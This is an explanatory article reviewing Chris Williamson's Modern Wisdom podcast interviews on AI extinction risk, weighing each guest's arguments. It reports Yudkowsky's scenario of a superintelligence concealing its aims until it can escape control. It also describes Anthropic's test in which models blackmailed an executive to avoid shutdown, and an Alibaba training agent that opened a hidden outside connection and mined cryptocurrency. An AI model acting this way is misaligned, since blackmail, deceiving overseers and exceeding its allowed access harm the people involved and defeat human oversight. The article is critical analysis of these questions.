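# Chris Williamson's Modern Wisdom interviews on AI existential risk

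## Who is Chris Williamson, and which episodes on AI risk has he run?

Chris Williamson is an English podcaster, born in Stockton-on-Tees in 1988, who hosts *Modern Wisdom*, a show of long interviews with psychologists, authors, athletes and entrepreneurs. Between July 2023 and July 2026 he ran at least five episodes on whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or take control from it. He came to the subject as a layman, having studied business and then international marketing at Newcastle University and made his first career in nightclubs.

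While he was a student, Williamson and a friend took on a franchise of Carnage, which organises student bar crawls, and then moved into club promotion. Their firm kept the ticket money and the clubs kept the bar takings. He told the BBC for its October 2022 profile, *Chris Williamson*, that the business had brought more than a million people into clubs over 14 years. Being well known helps a promoter, so he went on the ITV dating show *Take Me Out* in 2012 and joined the first series of *Love Island*, in which young single people pair off while living together in a villa, in 2015. The other contestants voted him out on day 19. He has said that the villa showed him he was playing a role, and that he began looking for something else in long podcast conversations, including Joe Rogan's.

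He started *Modern Wisdom* in February 2018. Hewitson's ITV News piece, *Love Island star to podcast guru* (2022), reports that he recorded the first episode in the office of his events company, with a USB microphone and an iPhone propped on a pile of books. For two and a half years the show drew about 1,000 plays a week, and in its first year on YouTube it earned £25. During the 2020 lockdown Williamson decided to treat it as a job. He increased his output to three episodes a week, hired a speech coach and pursued better-known guests. By October 2022 he had moved to Austin, Texas, and appeared on Rogan's show. *Modern Wisdom* had by then passed 80 million downloads and had 525,000 YouTube subscribers.

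By December 2025 the YouTube channel had grown to more than seven times that size, with over four million subscribers and over a billion views. Everything-PR News' *Chris Williamson*, a trade-press profile from June 2026, describes the audience as mostly men between 25 and 45 with high incomes, and estimates the show's yearly revenue at $15–25 million, mainly from sponsors. It gives no method for either claim, and a subscriber count does not measure how many people heard any one interview. Still, the show ranks among business and self-development podcasts, and most of its listeners presumably came for advice on work, health and relationships rather than machine learning.

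### Terms the guests use

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue goals that its makers intend and that are good for people. A system can meet one of these conditions without the other, since a model that does what a malicious maker intends is still bad for everyone else. The phrase "the alignment problem" reached many general readers through Brian Christian's 2020 book of that name. The podcast Brain Inspired, in its notes to an interview with Christian, contrasts AI that does what people want with AI that compromises their values by carrying out harmful tasks.

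An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, later one of Williamson's guests, gave the term roughly this meaning in a 2002 paper. Even if people lived on comfortably under machines they could never again overrule, that could count as an existential catastrophe if the loss was large enough.

### The episodes

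The table covers only interviews about the dangers of advanced AI and leaves out those that mention the subject in passing.

| Episode | Date | Guest | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| #650 | 6 July 2023 | Geoffrey Miller | Professor of evolutionary psychology at the University of New Mexico |
| #803 | 29 June 2024 | Nick Bostrom | Philosopher; founder of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; author of *Superintelligence* (2014) |
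| #1011 | 25 October 2025 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught alignment researcher; co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley |
| #1079 | 2 April 2026 | Tristan Harris | Former design ethicist at Google; co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology |
| #1122 | 11 July 2026 | Robert Wright | Journalist; author of *The Moral Animal* and *Nonzero* |

Miller's interview came out just over seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, and about five weeks after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Miller was a natural first choice for Williamson, because evolutionary psychology is one of the show's regular subjects and Miller had published in the late 1980s on the design of neural networks. The notes to Williamson's *How Dangerous Is The Threat Of AI To Humanity?* list broad introductory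 topics: the main risks from AI, the three largest existential risks of any kind, whether an LLM could become conscious simply by growing more powerful, and whether making an AGI would be like creating a god or a demon.

The next episode, Bostrom's "Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?", came a year later. It followed his book *Deep Utopia*, published that spring, about what people would live for if AI went well and solved their practical problems. About ten weeks before the episode, Oxford had closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the centre for research on existential risk that he had led since 2005. Of the five guests, he has the longest academic record on the subject, and much of the vocabulary the others use comes from *Superintelligence*.

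Yudkowsky appeared 16 months later, in "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". He and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the month before. Yudkowsky has no university degree and has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, at first largely outside the academic field and often in opposition to it.

Before he turned to AI, Harris became known as a critic of social media apps built to hold their users' attention, a case he argued in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. According to StationLM's *AI Expert Warns*, a machine-generated summary of his interview with Williamson, people inside AI laboratories called his organisation in January 2023 to warn of an arms race that nobody controlled. The summary also credits him with producing *The AI Doc*, a film about the technology. Williamson's *Modern Wisdom* listing titles the episode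 "AI Expert Warns: 'This Is The Last Mistake We'll Ever Make'" and introduces Harris as a "tech ethicist, entrepreneur, and a speaker". "AI expert" therefore overstates his training, as his expertise is in what technology companies have an incentive to build.

Wright, the July 2026 guest, is a journalist who has written for much of his career about evolution and cooperation between societies. *The Moral Animal* introduced many general readers to evolutionary psychology, and *Nonzero* argued that people tend to become part of larger and larger systems of mutual dependence over the course of history. He therefore approaches AI partly as a problem between governments.

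The interviews have become more frequent. Williamson published two in the 27 months from the start of July 2023, and then three in less than nine months. The growth of AI is probably part of the reason, but release dates matter too, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky each had a new book and Harris had a film to discuss. AI risk is still a small part of the programme. The five interviews make up about one per cent of the 473 episodes numbered 650 to 1122. From 23 February to 16 March 2026, Williamson released ten episodes, on subjects including narcissism, careers, the decline of sex and the prospects for human life on Mars.

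One of those ten did concern AI, but its usefulness rather than its dangers. On 5 March, four weeks before the Harris episode, Williamson interviewed Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about concentration and productivity. In his episode notes, Williamson asks whether AI tools have been as transformative as their sellers claimed and whether AI in the workplace has so far been a disappointment. Someone could doubt the usefulness of current products, as Newport does, and still share Yudkowsky's fear that much stronger systems would be dangerous.

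I found no *Modern Wisdom* episode with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, though his name often appears in lists of Williamson's guests. He has made his case about AI risk to Lex Fridman, in *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, and to Steven Bartlett, in *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025).

### The balance of guests

All five guests think advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. Miller, Yudkowsky and Harris are openly alarmed and want companies to slow down or stop. Bostrom and Wright are also worried, but give more attention to the possibility of a good outcome. A regular listener would therefore have heard some disagreement about how likely disaster is and what to do about it, but very little about whether the danger is real.

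Only Yudkowsky has made technical alignment research his career, and his work has been mainly theoretical. He reasons about how a very capable agent would behave, and has not trained the large models that companies now sell. Miller's neural-network papers are much older, and Harris, who studied computer science at Stanford, worked on products. Much of the case for AI risk rests on incentives, the nature of goals and how states behave, and philosophers and journalists can argue about those as well as engineers can, so the guests' limited experience with building current models is not much of a handicap for a general audience. It matters more when they discuss what a particular model did in a particular test, because they are mostly passing on other people's findings, and neither they nor the host can easily say what the experiment's designers would add or take back.

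None of the five guests runs an AI company or rejects the extinction argument. Both kinds of guest do appear on long podcasts. Fridman has interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks talk of human extinction is badly mistaken. Williamson has interviewed at least one prominent doubter, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. But Hewitson listed Pinker as a past guest in March 2022, more than a year before Miller's episode, so Pinker could not have responded in that interview to the arguments Williamson's later guests made.

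## What have his guests argued about AI danger?

Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic of the five guests, expects a superintelligence to kill everyone while pursuing some aim that has little to do with people. In Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), he bases his argument on how companies make AI systems, what goals those systems would end up with, and what a far more capable being could do to achieve them. Steven Pinker's objection that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate does not answer Yudkowsky, because the AI he describes would not need such a wish to kill everyone.

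### Yudkowsky on why everyone would die

Yudkowsky describes AI systems as grown rather than programmed because of how they are made. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually find the line that caused a fault. To make an LLM, engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, feed it text and measure how badly it predicts each next word. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network writes fluently, but nobody chose the final numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them what the system will do in a new situation.

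Yudkowsky points to chatbots that have drawn users into delusions or helped to break up marriages. A chatbot may then defend the state it has produced, much as a thermostat holds a room at one temperature. Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that machines can have something like preferences. A simpler explanation is that companies train chatbots partly on users' approval, and deluded users approve of chatbots that agree with them. His argument at this point requires only that the companies released behaviour they had not intended, which is true under either explanation.

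He once believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out the right thing to do and then do it. He gave up that belief because he knows of no rule of computation that links being good at reaching goals to having good ones. He grants that some people may become kinder as they become smarter, but says that there are also smart sociopaths, and that an AI would be more alien than either. He also argues that an AI would not correct its goals later. If someone offered it a pill that would make it share human goals, it would refuse because it would judge the pill by its existing goals.

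A superintelligent AI would at first depend on human data centres and power stations. According to Shortform's summary, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), Yudkowsky expects it to build its own infrastructure and to avoid doing anything that would make people switch it off until it could sustain itself. He expects it then to escape their control. He does not claim to know which weapons it would have, but his guesses include an engineered virus and mosquito-sized drones carrying a lethal toxin. He compares humanity to Aztecs watching the approach of a ship they could not have built, and to people in 1825 facing a portal from which a modern tank might emerge. These comparisons make it plausible that a superintelligence would surprise us, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it could turn an idea into working factories, which takes materials and experiments as well as thought.

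People might then die as a side effect. Factories that build more factories would multiply until their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable, or until solar panels around the sun blocked its light. Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein, in an analogy that Newport quotes in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, that builders who put a skyscraper on an ant heap are not trying to kill the ants. An AI could also use people as raw material, by burning organic matter for energy or building with the atoms in human bodies. Finally, people are a threat to the AI because they could fire nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence.

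The danger is worse because people couldn't learn from a failure. When early aviators crashed, others improved the design, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody to improve anything. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts, but expects them to fail on the first, because AI capabilities are growing much faster than knowledge of how to align them. He predicts that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. His co-author Nate Soares set the same condition in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast.

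The weakest step in the argument is the move from "the first failure is final" to "we will fail". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, disputed it in his 2022 essay *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argues that they can learn useful things before then. He says researchers can catch weaker systems deceiving people, study the causes, test remedies and use the systems to speed up the research.

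Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that people learn all such lessons from AIs too weak to kill everyone, and must then apply them to one that is strong enough. An AI that behaves well because people could still switch it off may pass the same tests as a harmless one. The book compares this to space probes that engineers tested on the ground and then lost to faults that appeared only when the probes were out of reach. This is a good reason to doubt that success with weak systems guarantees success later, but failure would be nearly certain only if almost none of the earlier lessons carried over.

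Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. He also thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a system able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

Yudkowsky wants an international treaty, including the United States and China, to stop any further escalation of AI capabilities. He compares this to the avoidance of nuclear war, which he credits to leaders who understood that they would die in it too. He asks voters to call their representatives and join marches, so that politicians who now feel free to discuss only AI's effect on jobs can also talk about extinction. The book goes further, proposing international monitoring of even small clusters of advanced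 chips and, if necessary, military strikes on data centres that defy the ban. However, the leaders who avoided nuclear war had seen Hiroshima, while today's leaders have seen no comparable demonstration of superintelligence and, if Yudkowsky is right about the first failure, would not survive one.

### Harris on losing control to AI that works

Harris starts with competition between companies. He told Williamson that a social media firm that gave up autoplaying videos would lose its users to firms that kept them, so every firm keeps them. AI companies are in the same position. Anthropic presents itself as the careful one, but in the transcript published by StationLM, Harris argues that if it released weaker models, or released them later, it would lose customers, investors and its place in policy discussions. In this race dynamic, each company speeds up because it expects its rivals to, even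 if all of them would prefer to go slowly. Harris adds that executives who think the outcome is inevitable decide they may as well get there first, and that this helps bring the outcome about.

He also cites an estimate by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, that companies and funders spend 2,000 times as much on making AI powerful as on making it controllable. This ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety work, since teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to both control and sell.

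His more original contribution to the series is an account of how people could lose control even if alignment succeeds and no AI disobeys anyone. Suppose a board finds that an AI makes more money than its chief executive. The board has reason to install the AI, and a rival may do so if it declines. Generals, programmers, therapists and presidents face the same comparison, each on some narrow measure of performance. Each replacement may look sensible by itself, but together they leave AIs dealing mostly with other AIs, and people unable to follow the decisions or overrule them. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, brought the term into wide use.

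Harris then asks why governments would look after people whose work they no longer needed. He draws on Luke Drago, who wrote about an "intelligence curse" by analogy with the resource curse. When a state gets most of its income from oil, it has reason to invest in wells and pipelines and less reason to invest in schools and hospitals. Harris argues that a state that got most of its income from AI companies and data centres would likewise have less reason to invest in its people. Workers would also lose the power to strike. Aligning the AI with its owner's wishes does not help, because it gives the owner no new reason to ask for things that benefit everyone else, and a more reliable AI is a better replacement for workers.

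Scholars dispute the resource curse, which Harris calls a well-known fact of economics. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway, which Harris holds up as a model, put its oil money into a fund for the public. But it was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, which suggests that citizens need to secure their share before the money arrives. Harris makes a similar point when he says that people's political voice is about to stop mattering.

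Elections also weaken the analogy. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, because pensioners vote. A government that needed neither workers nor human soldiers could ignore an election more safely than governments can now, but that is a claim about coups and the rule of law, and the source of a state's revenue isn't enough to establish it. Harris also concedes that he does not know who would buy the AI companies' products once most people had no wages.

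He wants international limits on dangerous AI, legal liability for developers, a ban on legal personhood for AI and an inspection system that draws on experience with nuclear monitoring. He cites the Indus Waters Treaty as evidence that enemies can cooperate, and says India and Pakistan signed it during a shooting war. In fact they signed it in 1960, between the wars of 1947–48 and 1965. The treaty did survive later wars, which supports his point nearly as well, although India suspended it in 2025.

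### Three findings from the Harris interview

In his argument about disempowerment, Harris assumes that AI is obedient, so the argument does not depend on any of the experiments he and Williamson discussed. They used those experiments to argue that current AI systems already misbehave or degrade in unexpected ways.

The best known is Anthropic's blackmail test, from its 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*. Researchers gave a model control of the email account of a fictional company, along with instructions to advance American industry. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Harris told Williamson that all the other models tested blackmailed the executive 79% to 96% of the time. That range covers only five models, one from each of five developers:

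| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Anthropic tested 16 models in all. In versions of the scenario that the researchers adapted for them, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick used blackmail in 12% of runs, OpenAI's o3 in 9% and its o4-mini in 1%. Harris said that the company was simulated, but not that the researchers had deliberately closed off most of the model's other options. He also left out that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in actual use. The experiment shows that several leading models of mid-2025 would choose to cause serious harm under contrived pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often such pressure arises.

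The Alibaba case was an incident during training rather than an experiment. *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper from the end of 2025 about an AI agent called ROME, describes it in a short passage. The agent was learning by trial and reward, and could run code, when Alibaba's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The engineers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attack, then matched the alerts to times when the agent had been running code. In one episode, it had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. It had also used some of the processors allotted to its training to mine cryptocurrency, though it hadn't been prompted to.

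Harris read out much of this accurately but added a motive, suggesting that the system wanted more resources so that it could go on helping its user. The paper describes the behaviour as an instrumental side effect of training and contains no evidence of such a plan. Harris also didn't mention that the paper omits the number of mining episodes, the sum earned and any log that an outsider could check. The incident is good evidence that training can produce unauthorised actions, but weak evidence about why they occur.

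Williamson himself brought up *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), a study by Shuo Xing, Junyuan Hong and colleagues. The researchers continued training four small models, the largest with eight billion parameters, on posts from Twitter. Some versions received short, very popular posts, and others received an equal amount of longer, less popular ones. In a separate comparison, they sorted posts by content quality.

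Williamson read out that reasoning fell by 23% and long-context memory by 30%. In the popularity comparison, the score on a test of science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2 as the share of junk in the added data rose from none to all, a loss of 17.7 points or about 24% of the original score. On a test of finding words in a long text, the score fell from 84.4 to 52.3, a loss of 32 points or 38%, so his second figure was too low if he meant a percentage of the original score. He left out that the models were small and that the headline numbers compare all junk with none. The rises in "narcissism" and "psychopathy" came from the models' answers to a personality questionnaire. Further training on clean data repaired part of the damage. The remedies the researchers tried did not repair the rest, but that does not prove the claim in Williamson's text that the damage is permanent.

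### Miller, Bostrom and Wright

Williamson's notes to the Miller episode list the questions but not Miller's answers. In another interview, Shapira's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development* for the podcast Doom Debates, Miller puts the chance of doom at 50%, and his main scenario is an arms race that ends in an unaligned superintelligence. He suspects alignment may be impossible even in principle, because people might never manage to state the right goals or make a trained system adopt them. He also doubts a superintelligence could solve the problem for us, because it would lack the wisdom that human cultures have built up.

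Miller calls the rush to build such systems "frankly evil", and the moral language is part of his strategy. In a 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, he argued that a public backlash could slow AI faster than regulation. If people came to see AGI research as shameful, companies would struggle to recruit staff and raise money before any legislature acted. Stigma can also spread across borders without a treaty, but it may drive away the most conscientious researchers first.

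Bostrom spent most of his Modern Wisdom episode, *Are We Headed For AI Utopia Or Disaster?*, on what happens if AI goes well. According to the chapter times, about 50 of its 88 minutes cover kinds of utopia, human desires, the value of daily struggles and related topics, and the last seven cover the state of AI safety. His book *Deep Utopia* explains the problem with a "solved world", where machines would replace more than paid work. Exercise would lose its practical purpose if a drug kept people fit, and so would much of parenting if a machine did it better. Bostrom thinks people could still find value in pleasure, rich experience and purposes they set for themselves, including games and traditions. He also spent ten minutes on the moral status of non-human minds, so he may think a good future has to be good for some machines too.

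Wright expects disruption first. In Lichtenberg's *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (2026), an interview published shortly before his *Modern Wisdom* episode, he predicts upheaval in politics, families and people's psychology as well as in jobs. According to Shortform's *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?* (2026), he told Williamson that he fears AI-designed bioweapons and AI hackers that copy themselves between data centres. He also thinks arms control will be harder than for nuclear weapons, because countries can develop AI quickly and in secret.

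Wright thinks rivalry with China makes all of this worse, because American companies use it as a reason to resist safety measures. He told Lichtenberg that the race mentality of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a "suicidal ideology", and complained that Amodei had predicted self-improving AI for years without preparing a plan for international coordination. Wright wants more contact between researchers in the two countries, which would build trust and make secret projects harder to hide. He also wants negotiators to practise "cognitive empathy", which means understanding how a rival sees things, whether or not they like the rival. This would help most where mutual suspicion drives the race, and less where a government or company expects to win it.

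He does not think doom is inevitable. A superintelligence might see that conscious beings matter morally and treat people well, much as people spare dogs. Or, as the computer scientist Ed Fredkin suggested, it might ignore us the way people ignore squirrels.

### Where the guests disagree

Wright's squirrel analogy and Yudkowsky's ant analogy describe nearly the same relationship, but the two men draw opposite conclusions. Squirrels do well where people leave them trees. If a superintelligence wanted only a little of the Earth, its indifference might be harmless, but if it kept expanding, its indifference would be fatal. Wright's hope for a morally enlightened AI also contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence does not bring benevolence. However, Wright's hope requires only that such an AI be possible, while Yudkowsky's argument requires that it be very unlikely.

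Yudkowsky thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Miller puts the odds at even, and Wright thinks the outcome depends on how people behave. Harris gives no figure. He told Williamson that he was not hopeful, but that the world could still change course.

Yudkowsky wants a treaty to halt the growth of AI capabilities. Miller questions the need to hurry, since alignment might take millennia, and his reasoning would imply a permanent ban if alignment proved impossible. Harris prefers to talk about steering and brakes, and resists being called a "pause or stop person". But when Williamson asked what he would do if he could coordinate everyone, Harris sided with the AI developers who, he said, would most like to stop and take their time. Wright would slow development through cooperation between governments.

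Bostrom is the guest least in favour of a long halt. In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die unless medicine improves enormously. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting if only the interests of people already living are counted. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The comparison wouldn't persuade Yudkowsky, who thinks the surgery would kill the patient. It also leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the surgery failed.

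## What does Williamson ask about AI danger, and how hard does he press?

Williamson most often asks whether a very capable AI would also be good, how soon it might arrive, whether its makers can be trusted, and whether countries could agree to stop. Listeners need no technical knowledge to follow these questions. StationLM's transcript of the Harris episode quotes him at length. Published summaries of the Yudkowsky and Wright interviews mostly list topics, so they show what came up better than they show how hard he pressed.

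### Questions he returns to

When Harris said that companies were adding power to AI without adding wisdom, Williamson asked why they couldn't program wisdom in too. Harris replied that in a sense they could, because wisdom lies in design choices, and went back to his example of autoplay. His answer was about the makers' wisdom, although Williamson had asked about the machine's. Williamson and Yudkowsky discussed the same subject when they talked about intelligence and benevolence. Modern Wisdom's notes to the Wright episode list a chapter of nearly seven minutes called "Will AI Have Humanity Built-In?"

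Williamson asked Harris directly how long we have. Harris said nobody knew and that it was braver to ask how people should behave if things were to go well. This was evasive, since he had already said that companies planned to hand AI research to AI within 12 months. Yudkowsky also declined to name a date, but he gave reasons. According to Modern Wisdom's episode summary, he pointed out that Enrico Fermi and the Wright brothers had badly misjudged how close their own breakthroughs were, and said the two or three years that AI companies cite might be right. Experts were too cautious in those cases, but they can also be too hopeful, as with fusion power, which physicists have expected within a few decades since the 1950s.

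Williamson also questioned whether LLMs can lead to AGI at all, suggesting to Harris that they were levelling off and that AGI might need an entirely new design. Harris said others were better qualified to judge, but argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, was very close because AI already wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic. Williamson could have asked how much of AI research consists of writing code, since researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. Yudkowsky had told him that larger versions of current systems might be enough, or that one more breakthrough as important as deep learning might be needed. By July 2026, talk of a plateau looked out of date. Wright told Williamson, according to Shortform's summary, that AI's programming ability was doubling every seven months and that the doubling time was shrinking.

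Williamson has also heard several explanations of why experts disagree. Bostrom told him that people's opinions about AI tend to reflect their personalities more than the evidence, according to Modern Wisdom's video summary. Yudkowsky put more weight on money. He compared AI companies to the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, who did enormous harm for modest profits after convincing themselves that they were doing none. In the Wright episode, someone, almost certainly Williamson, asks whether Geoffrey Hinton, who fears AI, or Yann LeCun, who doesn't, is "getting the future more right". Money alone doesn't easily explain their disagreement, because both are pioneers of neural networks who spent about a decade at large technology companies, Hinton at Google and LeCun at Meta.

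He brings the same suspicion to his questions about company leaders. Yudkowsky observed that Sam Altman once warned that AI might end the world and now talks more about unemployment, but added that the builders' motives were a separate matter from whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Williamson asked Harris whether some companies were behaving like their rivals but with better public relations, then answered his own question by arguing that Anthropic has the same incentives as everyone else.

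Williamson discussed consciousness with Miller in 2023 and again with Wright, who called it "the most stubborn mystery". Wright thinks neural networks handle meaning somewhat as brains do, but that nobody can tell whether they experience anything. Whether they do matters a great deal for how people should treat AI, but much less for extinction, because an AI could outmanoeuvre people without feeling anything.

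### Would there be any warning?

Williamson's most interesting question to Harris was whether AI is a unique kind of existential risk because it might not give warning signs. Smallpox starts with local outbreaks that doctors can try to contain, and climate change brings smoke, rising seas and extinctions long before its worst effects. AI, he suggested, may keep improving efficiency, quality of life and economic output until things go badly.

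Harris said it did. He credited the physicist Max Tegmark with the image of a view that keeps getting better until you go off the cliff. He said new cancer drugs and coding tools would arrive as the danger grew, and parents who had just finished the interview would go back to asking a chatbot about their baby and forget what they had heard. Five months earlier, Yudkowsky had given Williamson a similar image of people dancing through a field of daisies that ends in a cliff.

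But Harris then compared AI to an asteroid whose pull people can already feel, in fake nude images, deepfakes and lost jobs. Those are warning signs, and so are the blackmail tests and the Alibaba incident the two men had discussed earlier. Williamson's question is stronger if it is about what persuades people. Users enjoy the benefits of AI every day but mostly read about the warnings, and a deepfake doesn't look much like a small version of losing control of the world.

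Harris thinks people will act only after a catastrophe or a "shared near-death experience", and he hopes *The AI Doc* can provide that experience. He cited *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a precedent, and said it came before the first arms control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the two countries began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969. The film may have helped the later negotiations, but fear of nuclear war had already brought the governments together.

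### Could countries enforce a halt?

Any limit on AI requires rivals to cooperate, and Williamson doubts that they will. He told Wright that countries had worked together poorly even when COVID-19 threatened all of them. He pursued the problem further with Harris, asking a series of questions over much of the second half of the interview.

Williamson began with computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained its model with far less than its rivals used, and he supposed that a processor the size of the room they were sitting in might one day be enough to produce AGI. Someone could then ignore a moratorium unnoticed. He recalled Bostrom's example of a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb by putting sand in a microwave, something physics rules out only by luck.

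The example illustrates Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from his 2019 paper of that name. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition".

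That condition has three parts. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when each would gain by defecting. And people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over ten years.

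He considers four remedies: holding back dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, policing everyone closely enough to prevent the worst acts, and creating effective global governance. The right one depends on the technology. Microwave bombs would require surveillance of every kitchen. If only a few governments and large companies could build a weapon, they would have to accept limits and inspections, but everyone else could be left alone. Williamson's remark about computing power was therefore the most important step in his argument, because computing power determines which of these cases AI resembles.

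Harris agreed that the examples mattered but did not answer the point. Instead he talked about humanity's need for wisdom as its technology grows more powerful, and about an online consultation in which people would vote on how to govern AI. He could have said that before a developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, someone has to build the larger one. Limits on the largest systems would then slow the development of small ones too, though they would not stop someone who independently found a cheaper method.

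Williamson later asked Harris whether he would turn the rest of the world into a totalitarian state if that let him dictate what countries and companies did with AI. Harris said he did not want to create one. Williamson replied that the alternative might be the destruction of humanity. Harris recognised the dilemma as Bostrom's and said that if everyone had the power to destroy the world, global surveillance would be the only answer. He wanted a "narrow path" between chaos and dictatorship, but never said which he would choose if no such path existed.

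Rejecting a forced choice is reasonable when there is a third option, but Harris granted that someone could call that path impossible. He replied that people would find it only if they were committed to looking for it. Williamson didn't repeat the question. He added that governments almost never give power back, and compared this to a ratchet. Harris agreed and called for permanent checks on any central authority, but didn't explain who could enforce them against a body strong enough to control every AI company.

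Harris did better when Williamson asked how anyone would know if a country signed a moratorium and carried on in secret. Harris called it the hardest coordination problem humanity had ever faced, then drew a comparison with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, J. Robert Oppenheimer said that it was too late to stop their spread and that governments should have acted the day after the first test. Yet engineers and diplomats later developed satellite monitoring, seismic sensors and international inspections, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. For AI, Harris suggested monitoring data centres and using chips that report their location, and he referred listeners to a paper on verification by RAND, an American research organisation.

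Williamson helped Harris by suggesting that inspectors could look for heat and electricity use. This would work better for finding a large hidden data centre than for telling what a known one was doing, because a centre training a forbidden model may use about as much power as one serving millions of customers. Harris also said, correctly, that advanced chips depend on a small group of American allies, although he named Denmark when he presumably meant the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. He came closest to answering Williamson's first question when he conceded that the need for large clusters might not last.

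Finally, Williamson asked whether Harris would pause all model development if he had a "God's eye" power to coordinate everyone. Harris first reported only what AI developers would prefer. When Williamson asked again what Harris himself would do, he sided with the developers. Williamson did not ask how long the pause should last or what conditions should be met before it ended.

### How hard he presses

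Williamson is at his best when he asks simple questions. He asked Harris where AI companies' money would come from once people had no wages, a question so basic that a specialist might have avoided it. Williamson wondered aloud whether it was stupid to ask, but the question made Harris admit he had no answer.

He also challenges some of his guests' evidence. Harris mentioned a viral clip in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitates when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asks whether the human race should endure. Williamson, who has met Thiel, objected that the clip lacked context. The two men watched a longer version, and Williamson admitted that it did not look good and that Harris was right. Few interviewers check a claim during the conversation and then say they were wrong. But he conceded too much, because Thiel answers "yes" in the longer version, and neither man mentioned it.

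Williamson also challenged Harris over Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI friends could relieve loneliness. He asked whether this was so bad when people are already lonely, and compared it to weight-loss drugs, which are also an artificial solution to an artificial problem. Harris said that Zuckerberg's company had helped cause the loneliness. This explains why somemight distrust the company, but a lonely person could still be better off with the product. Williamson did not challenge Harris's answer and moved on to whether any company would voluntarily give up its most addictive features.

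Williamson pressed harder on what Harris wanted listeners to do. He said it is easy to ask people to delete social media because they can feel it making them miserable, but giving up AI would make their lives worse. Harris admitted that most people's experience of AI was not currently negative, but said a good experience now could still lead to a bad outcome. That is true, but it leaves his movement with a much harder request to make.

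Williamson more often helps his guest argue the central claim that AI is dangerous than challenges it. When Harris said that the United States had beaten China to social media and damaged itself by doing so, Williamson supplied the phrase "pyrrhic victory", and Harris went on using it. Williamson did raise the suspicion that people who worry about AI have watched too many films, but mainly to explain why the public might dismiss the danger. Harris answered by defending his sincerity and his finances, which did little to meet the objection, because someone sincere and unpaid can still be wrong.

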